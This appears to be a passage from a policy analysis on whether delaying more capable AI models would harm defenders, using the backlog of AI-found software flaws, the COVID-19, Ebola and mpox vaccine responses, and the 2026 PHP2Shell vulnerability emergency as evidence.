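The record supports the adoption reply well for volunteer-run projects with a large backlog of unpatched reports. Mythos would stay in use during a capability delay, and Anthropic had about 28,000 candidate flaws waiting for review in November. A year without a stronger model would probably not reduce the number of flaws these projects fix. They would lose mainly in quality, if the next model wrote reports and patches that took less of a maintainer's time or identified the few flaws that attackers will use.

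That holds for the projects on average. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of fewer than eight each, and some projects have surely fixed everything they received while others have hardly begun. We can't tell from the totals how many projects would run short of findings to fix in the first month of a delay.

The reply also applies to most of the software at hospitals and other organizations that install patches by hand, since Moody's figure suggests that they patch slowly even when attacks are already under way.

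The record contradicts the reply for software makers with paid engineers and automatic updates. If Mythos had arrived a year later, Firefox might have kept more than 240 of those flaws for another year, unless somebody found them without it. A delay that begins now would harm Mozilla less if Mythos has already found most of the flaws that AI can find in its browser. If the next model would find another few hundred that Mythos missed, the delay would do about as much harm as delaying Mythos would have.

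## Evidence from COVID-19: what the emergency sped up and what was already finished

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example supporting the readiness objection, which holds that finished defenses and methods matter most when a crisis speeds up adoption. In 2020, companies and regulators developed and authorized vaccines in under a year, a process that usually takes about ten, using methods that researchers had developed before anyone knew of the virus. How far this counts against delaying AI depends on how much of the speed came from those methods rather than from money, haste and looser rules.

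### The usual ten years

Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, collected data on 605 vaccine projects from 1998 to 2009. On average, a vaccine took 10.7 years to go from the start of laboratory and animal testing through regulatory review, and only 6 percent of candidates reached the market. The three phases of human trials took up three quarters of that time. Projects varied widely, and the figures leave out some of the earlier search for a design. *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* reports that the fastest vaccine developed before COVID-19, against mumps, took about five years.

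These averages include any months projects spent waiting for investors, volunteers or a committee's decision, so they can be much longer than the science requires. A crisis can remove much of that waiting.

### From a genetic sequence to an authorized vaccine

Scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health developed one of the first vaccines against it. The vaccine contains *messenger RNA* (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the *spike* that the virus uses to enter cells. A vaccinated person's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

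Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that they designed the vaccine within 24 hours of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and that production for human trials began within five days. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, and a second, larger trial began on May 29.

The final trial began on July 27, according to Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301* (2025). It enrolled 30,420 adults at 99 American sites. Half received two doses of the vaccine 28 days apart, and half received a placebo. In the placebo group, 185 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. That is 56.5 cases per 1,000 people per year without the vaccine and 3.3 with it, so the vaccine's efficacy was:

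1 − 3.3 / 56.5 = 0.94

Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine also uses mRNA, began recruiting for their final trial on the same day. They randomly assigned 43,548 people in six countries to the vaccine or a placebo, with doses 21 days apart. Among people with no sign of earlier infection, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19 after the second dose, an efficacy of 95 percent.

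Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 2. The United States followed on December 11 and authorized Moderna's vaccine on December 18, 343 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

| Stage | Average vaccine, 1998–2009 | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 18 months | 2 months |
| Phase 1 trial | 30 months | 2 months |
| Phase 2 trial | 34 months | 2 months |
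| Phase 3 trial | 32 months | 5 months, including review |
| Regulator's review | 15 months | |
| Total | 129 months | 11 months |

The trials of Moderna's vaccine overlapped, so its column shows the time from the start of each stage to the start of the next.

Designing the vaccine took one of the 343 days, so an AI model that designed it instantly would have moved the authorization from December 18 to December 17. Designs were also plentiful. In December 2020, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* counted 61 COVID-19 vaccines in human trials and 172 more in earlier development. Defenders were short of proof that a design worked, and then of doses, as we would expect if the adoption reply is right.

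The rapid spread of the virus in late 2020 helped Moderna show quickly that its vaccine worked, because a trial like Moderna's ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease. If infections had been a tenth as common, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers, or ten times as long, to count the same number of cases. Nobody can run such a trial before a virus starts spreading among people. Defenders can therefore have a design, a factory and safety data ready in advance, but they must usually wait for the crisis to learn how well the vaccine protects people.

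### What emergency authorization required

The United States authorized both vaccines for emergency use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can grant this authorization only after a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a threat of one and the health secretary then declares that it justifies emergency use. For COVID-19, the health secretary made the determination on February 4, 2020, and issued the declaration covering drugs and vaccines on March 27.

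The agency's guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), explains what the FDA must then conclude about a product. The disease must be serious or life-threatening. All the available scientific evidence, taken together, must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against the disease. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative, though an approved product counts as unavailable if supplies can't meet the need.

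Under the "may be effective" standard, the FDA can authorize a product based on animal experiments or small trials. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) notes that this lower standard gives the FDA flexibility. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for far more than the legal minimum because millions of healthy people would receive them. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial showing safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner", and for at least half the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their last dose.

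In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020) defended the two months of follow-up. They argued that harmful effects plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and that two months is also enough to show whether protection fades almost at once. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full license, so emergency authorization saved about four months on this requirement alone.

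Emergency authorization may have saved more time, because full approval also involves a longer review. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021, eight months after its emergency authorization. Moderna's received it on January 31, 2022, according to *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*, more than 13 months after authorization. These intervals probably overstate the time saved, because the companies and the FDA had less reason to hurry once people could get the vaccines. A fair range is four to 13 months, which is a large gain during a pandemic but a small part of the ten years a vaccine usually takes.

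US law also allows some of this work to happen before a crisis. According to the 2017 guidance, the FDA can authorize a product when there is only a significant potential for an emergency, and governments can stockpile products the FDA has not yet approved. So a backlog of vaccines waiting for approval can help in a crisis, but only if somebody has already made the doses and collected enough evidence.

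### Overlapping trials and early production

Companies also saved time by starting each trial before the previous one had finished. If Moderna had waited for six months of safety data after the second dose in each of its first two trials, the second trial would have begun no earlier than October 2020 and the third no earlier than May 2021. Those dates assume that every volunteer received a first dose on the day the trial opened. Overlapping the trials therefore saved more than nine months, about as much as a generous estimate of the time saved by emergency authorization.

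GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes other shortcuts. Some companies did certain animal studies during the human trials instead of before them. Some relied on safety data from other vaccines they had made by the same method. But every company tested its vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people.

If overlapping saved at least nine months and emergency authorization saved four to 13 months, together they explain perhaps two of the nearly ten years by which Moderna's vaccine was faster than the average. This split is rough because emergency authorization also shortens the follow-up that makes up part of an ordinary trial. Most of the remaining time saved must still have come from faster recruitment, plentiful money, frequent infections, earlier research and the lack of waiting between stages.

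Early production also saved time, by having doses ready when vaccines were authorized rather than by speeding up authorization. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defense departments started in May 2020, had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of the year. In some cases the government, rather than the company, would lose the money spent on large-scale production during the trials if the vaccine failed. The program supported six vaccines made in several different ways, which reduced the chance that all of them would fail.

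Emergency authorization and early production saved much more time together than either would have alone. If Pfizer had made doses early but needed a full license, the doses would have sat in freezers until August 2021. If the company had received emergency authorization but started large-scale production only after seeing the trial results, and production had taken six months to build up, most people would still have waited until that summer.

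Americans received the first doses on December 14, 2020, but production then became the limiting factor. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March. They lacked factory space, trained staff and materials. Supplies that had taken a week to arrive before the pandemic now took 4 to 12 weeks. The government provided engineers to expand factories, sped up visas for foreign technicians and issued orders giving vaccine makers priority for supplies. A better AI model might have helped to plan this work, but it could not have replaced the missing chemicals or factory space.

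### What researchers had finished before 2020

The one-day design depended on years of work on a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus infection first identified in 2012. The spike protein on the MERS virus changes shape when the virus enters a cell. The immune system should learn to recognize the shape the spike has before entry, because antibodies against that shape can stop the virus. But the protein is unstable, so a vaccine that contains it can teach the immune system the wrong shape.

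Some of the researchers who later designed Moderna's vaccine found that changing two of the spike's amino acids held it in its original shape. The same change worked on the spikes of MERS, SARS and a coronavirus that causes colds. When the new virus appeared, they only had to find the matching positions in its spike, which they did on a computer without first testing the result in a laboratory.

Corbett and colleagues had also tested the rest of the method by giving mice mRNA for the stabilized MERS spike, packed in tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. This mRNA protected the mice against an otherwise lethal dose of MERS and produced a stronger immune response than mRNA for the natural spike. The team calls this strategy *prototype-pathogen* research, which means studying one member of a virus family thoroughly so that the results carry over to its relatives.

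mRNA made production faster too. Corbett and colleagues write that preparing cells to make a protein vaccine, and producing enough of it for trials, typically takes more than a year, whereas a maker of mRNA vaccines needs only weeks. A factory can switch to a new virus by changing the instructions in the mRNA.

Yet in March 2020 no mRNA vaccine had reached the market, according to *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*. In the dispute over AI, supporters of the adoption reply can point out that a powerful method had existed for years without protecting anyone. Their critics can answer that the method was ready when the crisis came, and that people adopted it within a year.

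The German company CureVac's vaccine suggests that small details mattered. Like Moderna and BioNTech, CureVac made an mRNA vaccine that encodes the stabilized spike, but it was only 48.2 percent effective in its final trial, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. Moderna and BioNTech replaced one of the four building blocks of mRNA with a slightly altered one, while CureVac used the natural one. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* explains that this change makes the immune system less likely to react against the mRNA itself and helps cells make more of the protein. CureVac also gave a much smaller dose and ran its trial later, against newer variants of the virus, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the altered building block contributed.

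Earlier research may also have made success more likely. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* estimates the chance that a vaccine passes each stage of development. Multiplying its estimates gives a simple vaccine a 9 percent chance of passing every stage, and an unprecedented one only a 0.4 percent chance. At the rate for unprecedented vaccines, only one or two of the 233 candidates of December 2020 would have succeeded, allowing for the 61 that had already reached human trials. But by August 2021 the United States had authorized three, and other countries several more. Money and urgency may explain part of the difference, but vaccine makers also knew from the start which protein to use.

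### If that research had come later

A three-year delay would have mattered less for the discovery about altered building blocks than for the stabilized MERS spike. The discovery came out in 2005, so with the delay it would still have been 12 years old when the pandemic began, although some later research on mRNA might also have been late. The MERS work came out in 2017, and the same delay would have moved it to 2020, when vaccine makers needed it.

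Other vaccine options would still have existed. AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry instructions for the unstabilized spike, and Britain authorized it on December 30, 2020, four weeks after Pfizer's. China authorized vaccines made from killed coronavirus, a much older method. In the United States, the first authorized vaccine without mRNA was Johnson & Johnson's, on February 27, 2021, 11 weeks after Pfizer's. It also uses a carrier virus, but its spike is stabilized, so a delay to the MERS work would have affected it too.

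Without mRNA vaccines, the first vaccinations might have been delayed by only weeks or months, but protection would probably have been weaker. Johnson & Johnson's single dose was about 66 percent effective against moderate and severe disease, though part of its trial took place where newer variants were spreading. There would also have been fewer doses, unless other manufacturers had found enough factory space to replace the Pfizer and Moderna doses.

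The number of deaths at stake was very large. Watson and colleagues, in a 2022 modeling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, or 14.4 million if one counts only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Their study compares the vaccines with having none at all, so the figure is far too high for the loss of a single type. If *A* is the number of deaths that all vaccines prevented, *m* the share that mRNA vaccines prevented, and *r* the part of that share that other vaccines would have replaced:

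additional deaths without mRNA vaccines = *A* × *m* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose mRNA vaccines accounted for 40 percent of the 19.8 million deaths prevented. If other vaccines would have replaced half of that benefit, about four million more people would have died in the first year without mRNA vaccines. If they would have replaced 90 percent, about 800,000 more would have died. These percentages are invented, but even the favorable case shows that leaving a method unfinished can lead to many more deaths in a crisis, even when good substitutes exist.

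This strongly supports the readiness objection as it applies to methods. It is weaker evidence against delaying AI, because the researchers who stabilized the spike protein and altered the building blocks of mRNA did not depend on advanced AI models. Such research would continue today under a capability delay, only without the extra speed that the next models would have given it.

### Where the emergency did not help

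US testing went wrong in the first weeks. German researchers had published a test for the new virus in mid-January 2020. The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on February 4, but many state laboratories could not get it to work because of a faulty component. University and hospital laboratories had their own tests. The FDA usually let them use such tests without authorization, but they needed one during the declared emergency. On February 29 the agency allowed them to start before receiving it. By then the virus had been spreading for weeks among untested people.

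The readiness model assumes that a crisis raises the capacity of downstream steps. But here the emergency rules added an approval step for many laboratories and left the country dependent on a single faulty product. A better test design would not have helped laboratories that had designs but were not allowed to use them.

A crisis can also speed up the adoption of something useless. The FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients on March 28, the day after the health secretary's declaration. Doctors knew the drug and the government had a stock of it, but there was little evidence that it worked against COVID-19. In early June, a large British trial found that it did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, citing the lack of benefit and the risk of heart problems. As the readiness objection predicts, people in a hurry used what was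 available, but the drug did not work. A larger stock of finished defenses can therefore do harm if nobody can quickly find out which of them work.

Antibody treatments had the opposite problem. These are laboratory-made copies of the antibodies that a recovering person's immune system produces, and trials suggested that they kept high-risk patients out of the hospital. The FDA authorized the first in November 2020, but clinics left most of the early supply unused that winter. Patients had to get the infusion within ten days of their first symptoms, in a place where they would not infect others, and the nurses who could give it were busy with the winter wave. The pandemic had worsened the shortage of staff and space to give these drugs by filling the hospitals that were supposed to use them. In April 2021 the FDA withdrew the first treatment's authorization for use on its own because new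 variants resisted it.

In the spring of 2021, the United States began to have more vaccine than people willing to take it. The main constraint on vaccination had moved twice within six months, from proving that the vaccines worked to producing them, and then to people's willingness to take them. At the end of the year, about a third of eligible Americans were still not fully vaccinated, although the vaccines were free. Better vaccine design would not have directly relieved any of these constraints, though a vaccine with milder side effects might have persuaded some people who refused.

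Speed also limited what researchers could learn from the trials. Krause and Gruber warned that authorization alone should not lead companies to vaccinate their placebo groups, because comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers over several years shows how long protection lasts and whether rare harms appear. But volunteers at risk of a deadly disease had a strong claim to a vaccine that worked. Moderna's study report lists early unblinding, when volunteers learn which injection they received, among the events that ended the first part of its trial.

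### The steps that AI could shorten

Vaccine design took one day in 2020, so in a similar emergency AI could save time mainly at later steps. If a better model planned animal tests and production well enough to cut the time from sequence to first dose from 66 days to 33, the vaccine would arrive about a month earlier. That might save many lives, but it would shorten the total time by only a tenth. AI might also help companies choose trial sites where infections are about to rise, or prepare the thousands of pages that regulators review. It cannot make a volunteer's immune system respond faster, and regulators would need strong reasons to accept its predictions in place of two months of observation.

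Even useful tools may not reach the people who could use them. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biological security, complains in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that researchers often promise their AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers need it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether they can install it without a month of work. He proposes randomized trials to measure how much AI helps expert defenders, because researchers have so far concentrated on measuring how much it helps novices.

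Moulange's essay fits the adoption reply well. He reports that many academics who use AI got access to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, only months after their release, and that no large AI company has given his colleagues who work on pandemic preparedness a special program. Companies and governments could fix both problems during a capability delay, using models that already exist. But Moulange does not favor delay. He considers restrictions on AI progress unpalatable at best and sometimes seemingly impossible, and he wants defenders to get newer models before everyone else.

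He also argues that some tools help defense much more than others. AI that designs proteins can improve both vaccines and pathogens, but tools that detect engineered viruses and trace them to a laboratory don't help attackers and may deter them. The vaccine timeline is a poor guide for these tools, because a program that recognizes engineered sequences doesn't need volunteer trials or a factory. A better model could improve protection as soon as laboratories adopted it, so a delay would do more harm there than in vaccine design, provided that the laboratories were ready to use the program.

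AI's largest contribution to vaccines might come before a pandemic starts. The 2020 vaccine design took a day because researchers had already done the necessary research on coronaviruses. Corbett and colleagues note that 24 other virus families are known to infect people and that continued research on them would leave the world better prepared. A model that predicts how to stabilize a viral protein, or which design will produce the strongest immune response, could speed up that research. The AI-designed vaccine against a whole group of coronaviruses, described earlier, is an early example.

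For a rough estimate of how much a capability delay might slow this work, suppose that researchers with today's models can prepare vaccine methods for two virus families a year, and that the next generation of models would let them prepare four. They would finish all 24 families in six years if that generation arrived now, and in six and a half if it arrived a year late. With the delay, they would be two families behind for most of that time.

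Suppose also that the next pandemic is equally likely to come from any of the 24 families. With the two earlier estimates of pandemic risk, about 1 and 3 percent a year, the chance that it comes from a family left unprepared because of the delay is between 0.5 and 1.4 percent over the whole period. If the missing preparation postponed vaccination by three months, and each of those months would have saved as many lives as an average month in Watson and colleagues' estimate, about five million more people would die in such a pandemic. The expected number of additional deaths from the one-year delay would then be about 23,000 to 70,000.

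That is a substantial expected loss of life from a delay that would probably do no harm in an ordinary year. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that better AI would double the pace of the work. Pronker and colleagues' averages suggest that testing takes much longer than design, and preparing a virus family involves animal experiments and small human trials as well as computer predictions. If laboratories and money set the pace, so that the next models raised it by only a tenth, from 2 families a year to 2.2, the expected deaths from the delay would fall to between roughly 4,000 and 13,000. Governments could also reduce that number by paying for more laboratories during the delay, but they would have to do so in years without a pandemic, when funding for this kind of research has usually fallen.

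## Evidence from other emergencies: Ebola, mpox and the PHP flaws of 2026

COVID-19 may be a poor guide to other crises, because vaccine makers had several advantages. They could adapt an existing method in a day, governments paid for production before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and so many people caught the virus that trials ended within months. Useful defenses also existed before the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the mpox outbreak of 2022 and the software emergency of October 2026, but defenders were much less successful at getting them to people in time.

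### Ebola: a vaccine that waited for human trials

In 2005, Jones and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that a single injection of a new vaccine had protected monkeys against a normally lethal dose of Ebola. The vaccine is a livestock virus that carries Ebola's surface protein in place of its own, so the immune system learns to recognize Ebola. When Guinea reported an epidemic in March 2014, nobody had begun a human trial. All known Ebola outbreaks since 1976 had together caused fewer than 2,500 cases, so companies expected few customers.

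The epidemic ended the shortage of money and interest. In August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. That month Canada, whose government laboratory had developed the vaccine, offered up to 1,000 doses from a small batch meant for trials. Safety trials began in October, several of them in parallel, and the drug company Merck acquired the rights in November. In March 2015 researchers in Guinea began testing whether the vaccine protected people.

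The Ebola vaccine trial used a design called *ring vaccination*. Whenever doctors confirmed a new case, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The team randomly assigned each ring to be offered the vaccine either at once or 21 days later. The researchers counted only illnesses that began at least ten days after assignment, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. In the final results, which Henao-Restrepo and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2017, none of the 2,119 people who received the vaccine at once fell ill ten or more days after assignment, compared with 16 people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100 percent, though with so few cases the data were compatible with a figure as low as 69 percent.

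A trial needs cases of the disease, and money and urgency could not supply them. A trial in Liberia planned to enroll about 28,000 people, but it opened in February 2015, as the epidemic there was ending, and could not measure protection. The ring design succeeded in Guinea because it concentrated on the few people who were likely to be exposed to the virus.

By the end of March 2015, countries had reported about 25,000 of the epidemic's 28,600 cases, so the vaccine came too late for most victims. If researchers had finished safety trials before 2014, the Guinea trial might have started in October 2014 instead of March 2015. About 16,000 people fell ill in those five months. A trial in one country would have protected only a small fraction of them, but good early results could have led to wider vaccination near the peak.

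Supporters of the adoption reply can point to the nine years the vaccine waited for human trials, when a better design tool would only have added another candidate to the queue. But having even an untested candidate made a large difference once the crisis came. If researchers had started from nothing in March 2014 and taken the usual 18 months for laboratory and animal tests, the first volunteer would have received a dose in September 2015, when only a few people a week were still catching Ebola.

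The United States did not approve the Ebola vaccine until December 19, 2019, but health workers could use it earlier under trial rules. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak in August 2018, and health workers began vaccinating people a week later, eventually reaching more than 300,000. Even so, about 2,300 people died, partly because health workers faced attacks by armed groups and distrust from many residents.

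The same vaccine did not help in Uganda in 2022 because it does not protect against Sudan virus, the related species that caused that outbreak. Doses of a candidate vaccine for Sudan virus reached the country only after the last patient had recovered. Uganda kept a candidate and a trial plan ready for the next outbreak. When Sudan virus returned in January 2025, researchers started a ring trial four days after the government declared the outbreak.

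### Mpox: a licensed vaccine that was not in vials

Mpox causes fever and painful sores. In May 2022 it began to spread quickly in countries where it had been rare, mainly among men who have sex with men. Defenders started in a far better position than with Ebola. The United States had approved Jynneos, a vaccine against smallpox and mpox, in 2019, and the government already owned enough for millions of people.

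Most of the American vaccine supply was bulk liquid in Denmark, where the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, is based. The stockpile had once held many more finished doses, but about 20 million had expired. Officials then kept the vaccine in bulk, which lasts longer, and planned to turn it into a freeze-dried product with a longer shelf life. When the outbreak began, the stockpile in the United States held only about 2,400 usable doses, and the bulk liquid was enough for about 16 million more.

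That August, *The New York Times* reported that the health department had waited more than three weeks after the first American case before placing an order to bottle more vaccine. By then Bavarian Nordic had promised its filling line to other customers for months to come. Hundreds of thousands of finished doses were also held up in Denmark because the FDA had not yet inspected the plant that filled them, although European regulators had approved it. The FDA cleared the plant on July 27, ten weeks after the first American case.

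The emergency relaxed the rules on dose size. On August 9 the FDA issued an emergency authorization for giving adults a fifth of the normal dose between the layers of the skin instead of beneath it. The main evidence was a trial with about 500 volunteers, published in 2015, in which the smaller dose had produced a similar antibody response. The health department had about 441,000 vials left to distribute, each originally meant for one person. The number of doses available depended on how many a nurse could draw from each vial:

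| Doses drawn from each vial | Total doses |
|---|---|
| 1 (the original method) | 441,000 |
| 3 | 1,323,000 |
| 4 | 1,764,000 |
| 5 | 2,205,000 |

Many clinics got only three or four doses from each vial, and nurses had to learn an unfamiliar injection technique. Still, changing the rules at least tripled the supply within days, faster than any factory could have.

Vaccination came late in the outbreak. American cases peaked in early August, before most people at risk had received a second dose. In a survey that month, about half of the men who have sex with men said they had reduced their number of partners. Many of the people most exposed had already had the disease. Later American studies estimated that two doses gave 66 to 89 percent protection, so vaccination helped, but it was not the only reason the outbreak shrank.

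African countries, where mpox had circulated for decades, received almost none of this vaccine in 2022. The Democratic Republic of the Congo got its first doses in September 2024, after thousands more people had fallen ill. The vaccine had been licensed for five years, but richer countries had bought it.

A more capable AI model would have done little about these delays, since the missing steps were an order for bottling, an inspection and a decision to share. The exception is the freeze-dried version, because if better tools had let scientists finish it sooner, the stockpile might have held finished doses that had not expired.

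### PHP: from a secret repair to a public emergency

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one occurs when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP may then keep half-prepared data and later treat it as valid. The other occurs when an error leaves PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

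A developer had noticed signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The work stalled repeatedly because the team made decisions by consensus, had few people who knew that part of the code, and had no proof that an attack was possible. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

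On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Pearlman (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The security staff immediately made the repair their top priority and eventually worked on it around the clock. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

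So a discovery at the start of the pipeline unblocked a repair that people had failed to agree on for two years. The simple pipeline calculation leaves out this effect. If models able to build such attacks had come a year later, the repair might have stayed blocked for another year, but attackers might also have lacked the attack.

PHP's developers planned to publish the patch on October 22, after secretly giving it to the largest web hosts. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and the next morning another company released software that contained the fix. PHP's developers moved the release up to October 21. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives the release time as 14:00 UTC, while EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026)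 cites a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency that gives it as 13:40. The patch was public within a day of the leak and 71 days after Calif's report.

The emergency overcame the usual reluctance to take systems offline. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies told owners to patch at once or disconnect, and *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) describes governments across Europe doing so. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

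Owners still had to find their copies of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked. They also had to restart the server processes, because those already running would have kept using the flawed code.

Preparation made a large difference here. Deniz, a web developer, writes in *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) that his team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours. He credits automated upgrade routines and a list the team already had of which server ran which version. Deniz is promoting the tool that held the list, but his explanation is plausible, since other owners had to start by making such a list.

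### How fast sites patched and when attacks began

The best available figure for early patching comes from the security company Qualys, which found that owners had patched about 199,000 of 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13 percent, within 12 hours, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). That is about 16,600 an hour. At that rate, patching them all would take 13 months. The real pace must have varied, because some servers install updates automatically overnight and some owners wait for their supplier's version. The largest hosts had also received the patch early, so the share of installations patched in 12 hours is a poor measure of the share of web visitors who were protected.

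Many owners could not simply install the new release. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) examined 4.4 million PHP services exposed to the internet. Among those whose version it could identify, about 79 percent ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the developers published a minimal fix for three of those older versions as source code, but someone still had to turn it into an installable program.

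Reports of when attacks began differ mostly because they describe different events. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and one recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the patch. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that another decoy network received a suspicious request 16 hours before the patch, but those decoys cannot show whether an attack would have succeeded. CrowdSec blocked its first request on October 21, a little over three hours before the patch. All three companies can be right, since each sees only the traffic that reaches its own machines.

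Later, on October 24, a researcher published evidence that an attacker had taken over a decoy server. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first successful attack on the company's own decoys to October 28. The next day, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that a security firm alleged a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. The group reportedly combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of firewalls. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that by October 30 attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no known WordPress site.

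Headlines about "mass" attacks are also compatible with the small number of known victims. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) describes mass activity soon after the release, while CrowdSec found no mass exploitation by October 25. CrowdSec had recorded 1,187 internet addresses sending suspicious requests, but half of them sent only one. Most of this traffic was probing, since known attacks need several requests to the same server and only 24 addresses sent ten or more to one target.

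Defenders had time mainly because the attack was hard to carry out. CrowdSec reports that no public attack program worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. If one had appeared, attackers could have used it against millions of unpatched servers. After an earlier flaw, React2Shell, became public, the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, the security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) writes "We got lucky," though he also credits the secret distribution of patches with preventing many break-ins.

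In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Owners who had rushed to install the first patch had to update again.

### Whether a crisis of hours can use a backlog

In the readiness example, hospital staff had six months to work through their backlog of patches. PHP's users had only hours or days, and the only patch that mattered was the one for PHP2Shell, because fixing a thousand other flaws would not have stopped attackers from using that one.

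But a finished repair for the right flaw was very useful. If the flaws had leaked on August 12, the day after Calif's report, site owners would have had to either stay exposed or disconnect their sites while the developers wrote 10,000 lines of code. By October the repair was ready, and the developers could release it within a day. An unchecked report or an unfinished repair would have been much less useful.

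A backlog of uninstalled updates made matters worse. To get the one patch they needed, owners who had skipped years of PHP upgrades had to either move an old website to a new version in a hurry or compile the minimal repair. The hospital example is different because staff there can install any waiting patch without first installing the others.

Methods that were already in place worked faster than products that were already made. CrowdSec used the leaked details to write a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach PHP, and distributed it almost four hours before the official patch. The company's filtering software was already on its customers' servers, so it only had to send a new rule. Filters do not remove the flaw, and Deniz reports that someone got past Cloudflare's in a public contest, but the filters gave server owners time to patch.

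AI could shorten this kind of response by helping engineers write a filter or adapt a repair to an old version. But a model that arrived only after the leak would have to reach defenders and be connected to their systems within hours. In a crisis this short, delaying a capability can do harm only by depriving defenders of what they would have prepared or installed beforehand.

### When a ready defense pays off

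| Emergency | Ready at the start | What the emergency sped up | What still limited protection | Time to protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020 | A method for making vaccines | Trials, authorization and production | Proof, then doses, then willingness | 11 months from genetic sequence to US authorization of Moderna's vaccine |
| Ebola, 2014 | A vaccine tested in monkeys | Funding and human trials | Missing safety data, then too few cases | 12 months from Guinea's report to the ring trial |
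| Mpox, 2022 | A licensed vaccine, mostly in bulk | Permission for smaller doses | Bottling, inspection and distribution | 12 weeks from the first US case to smaller doses |
| PHP, 2026 | A nearly finished patch | Release and some installation | Old versions and missing inventories | 23 hours from leak to patch, and much longer for many servers |

The method that was ready when COVID-19 began achieved an unusual amount, but in every emergency, including COVID-19, some step after design limited protection. That step depended on how far people had taken the defense before the crisis, and each further step they had completed saved time that money could not easily save later.

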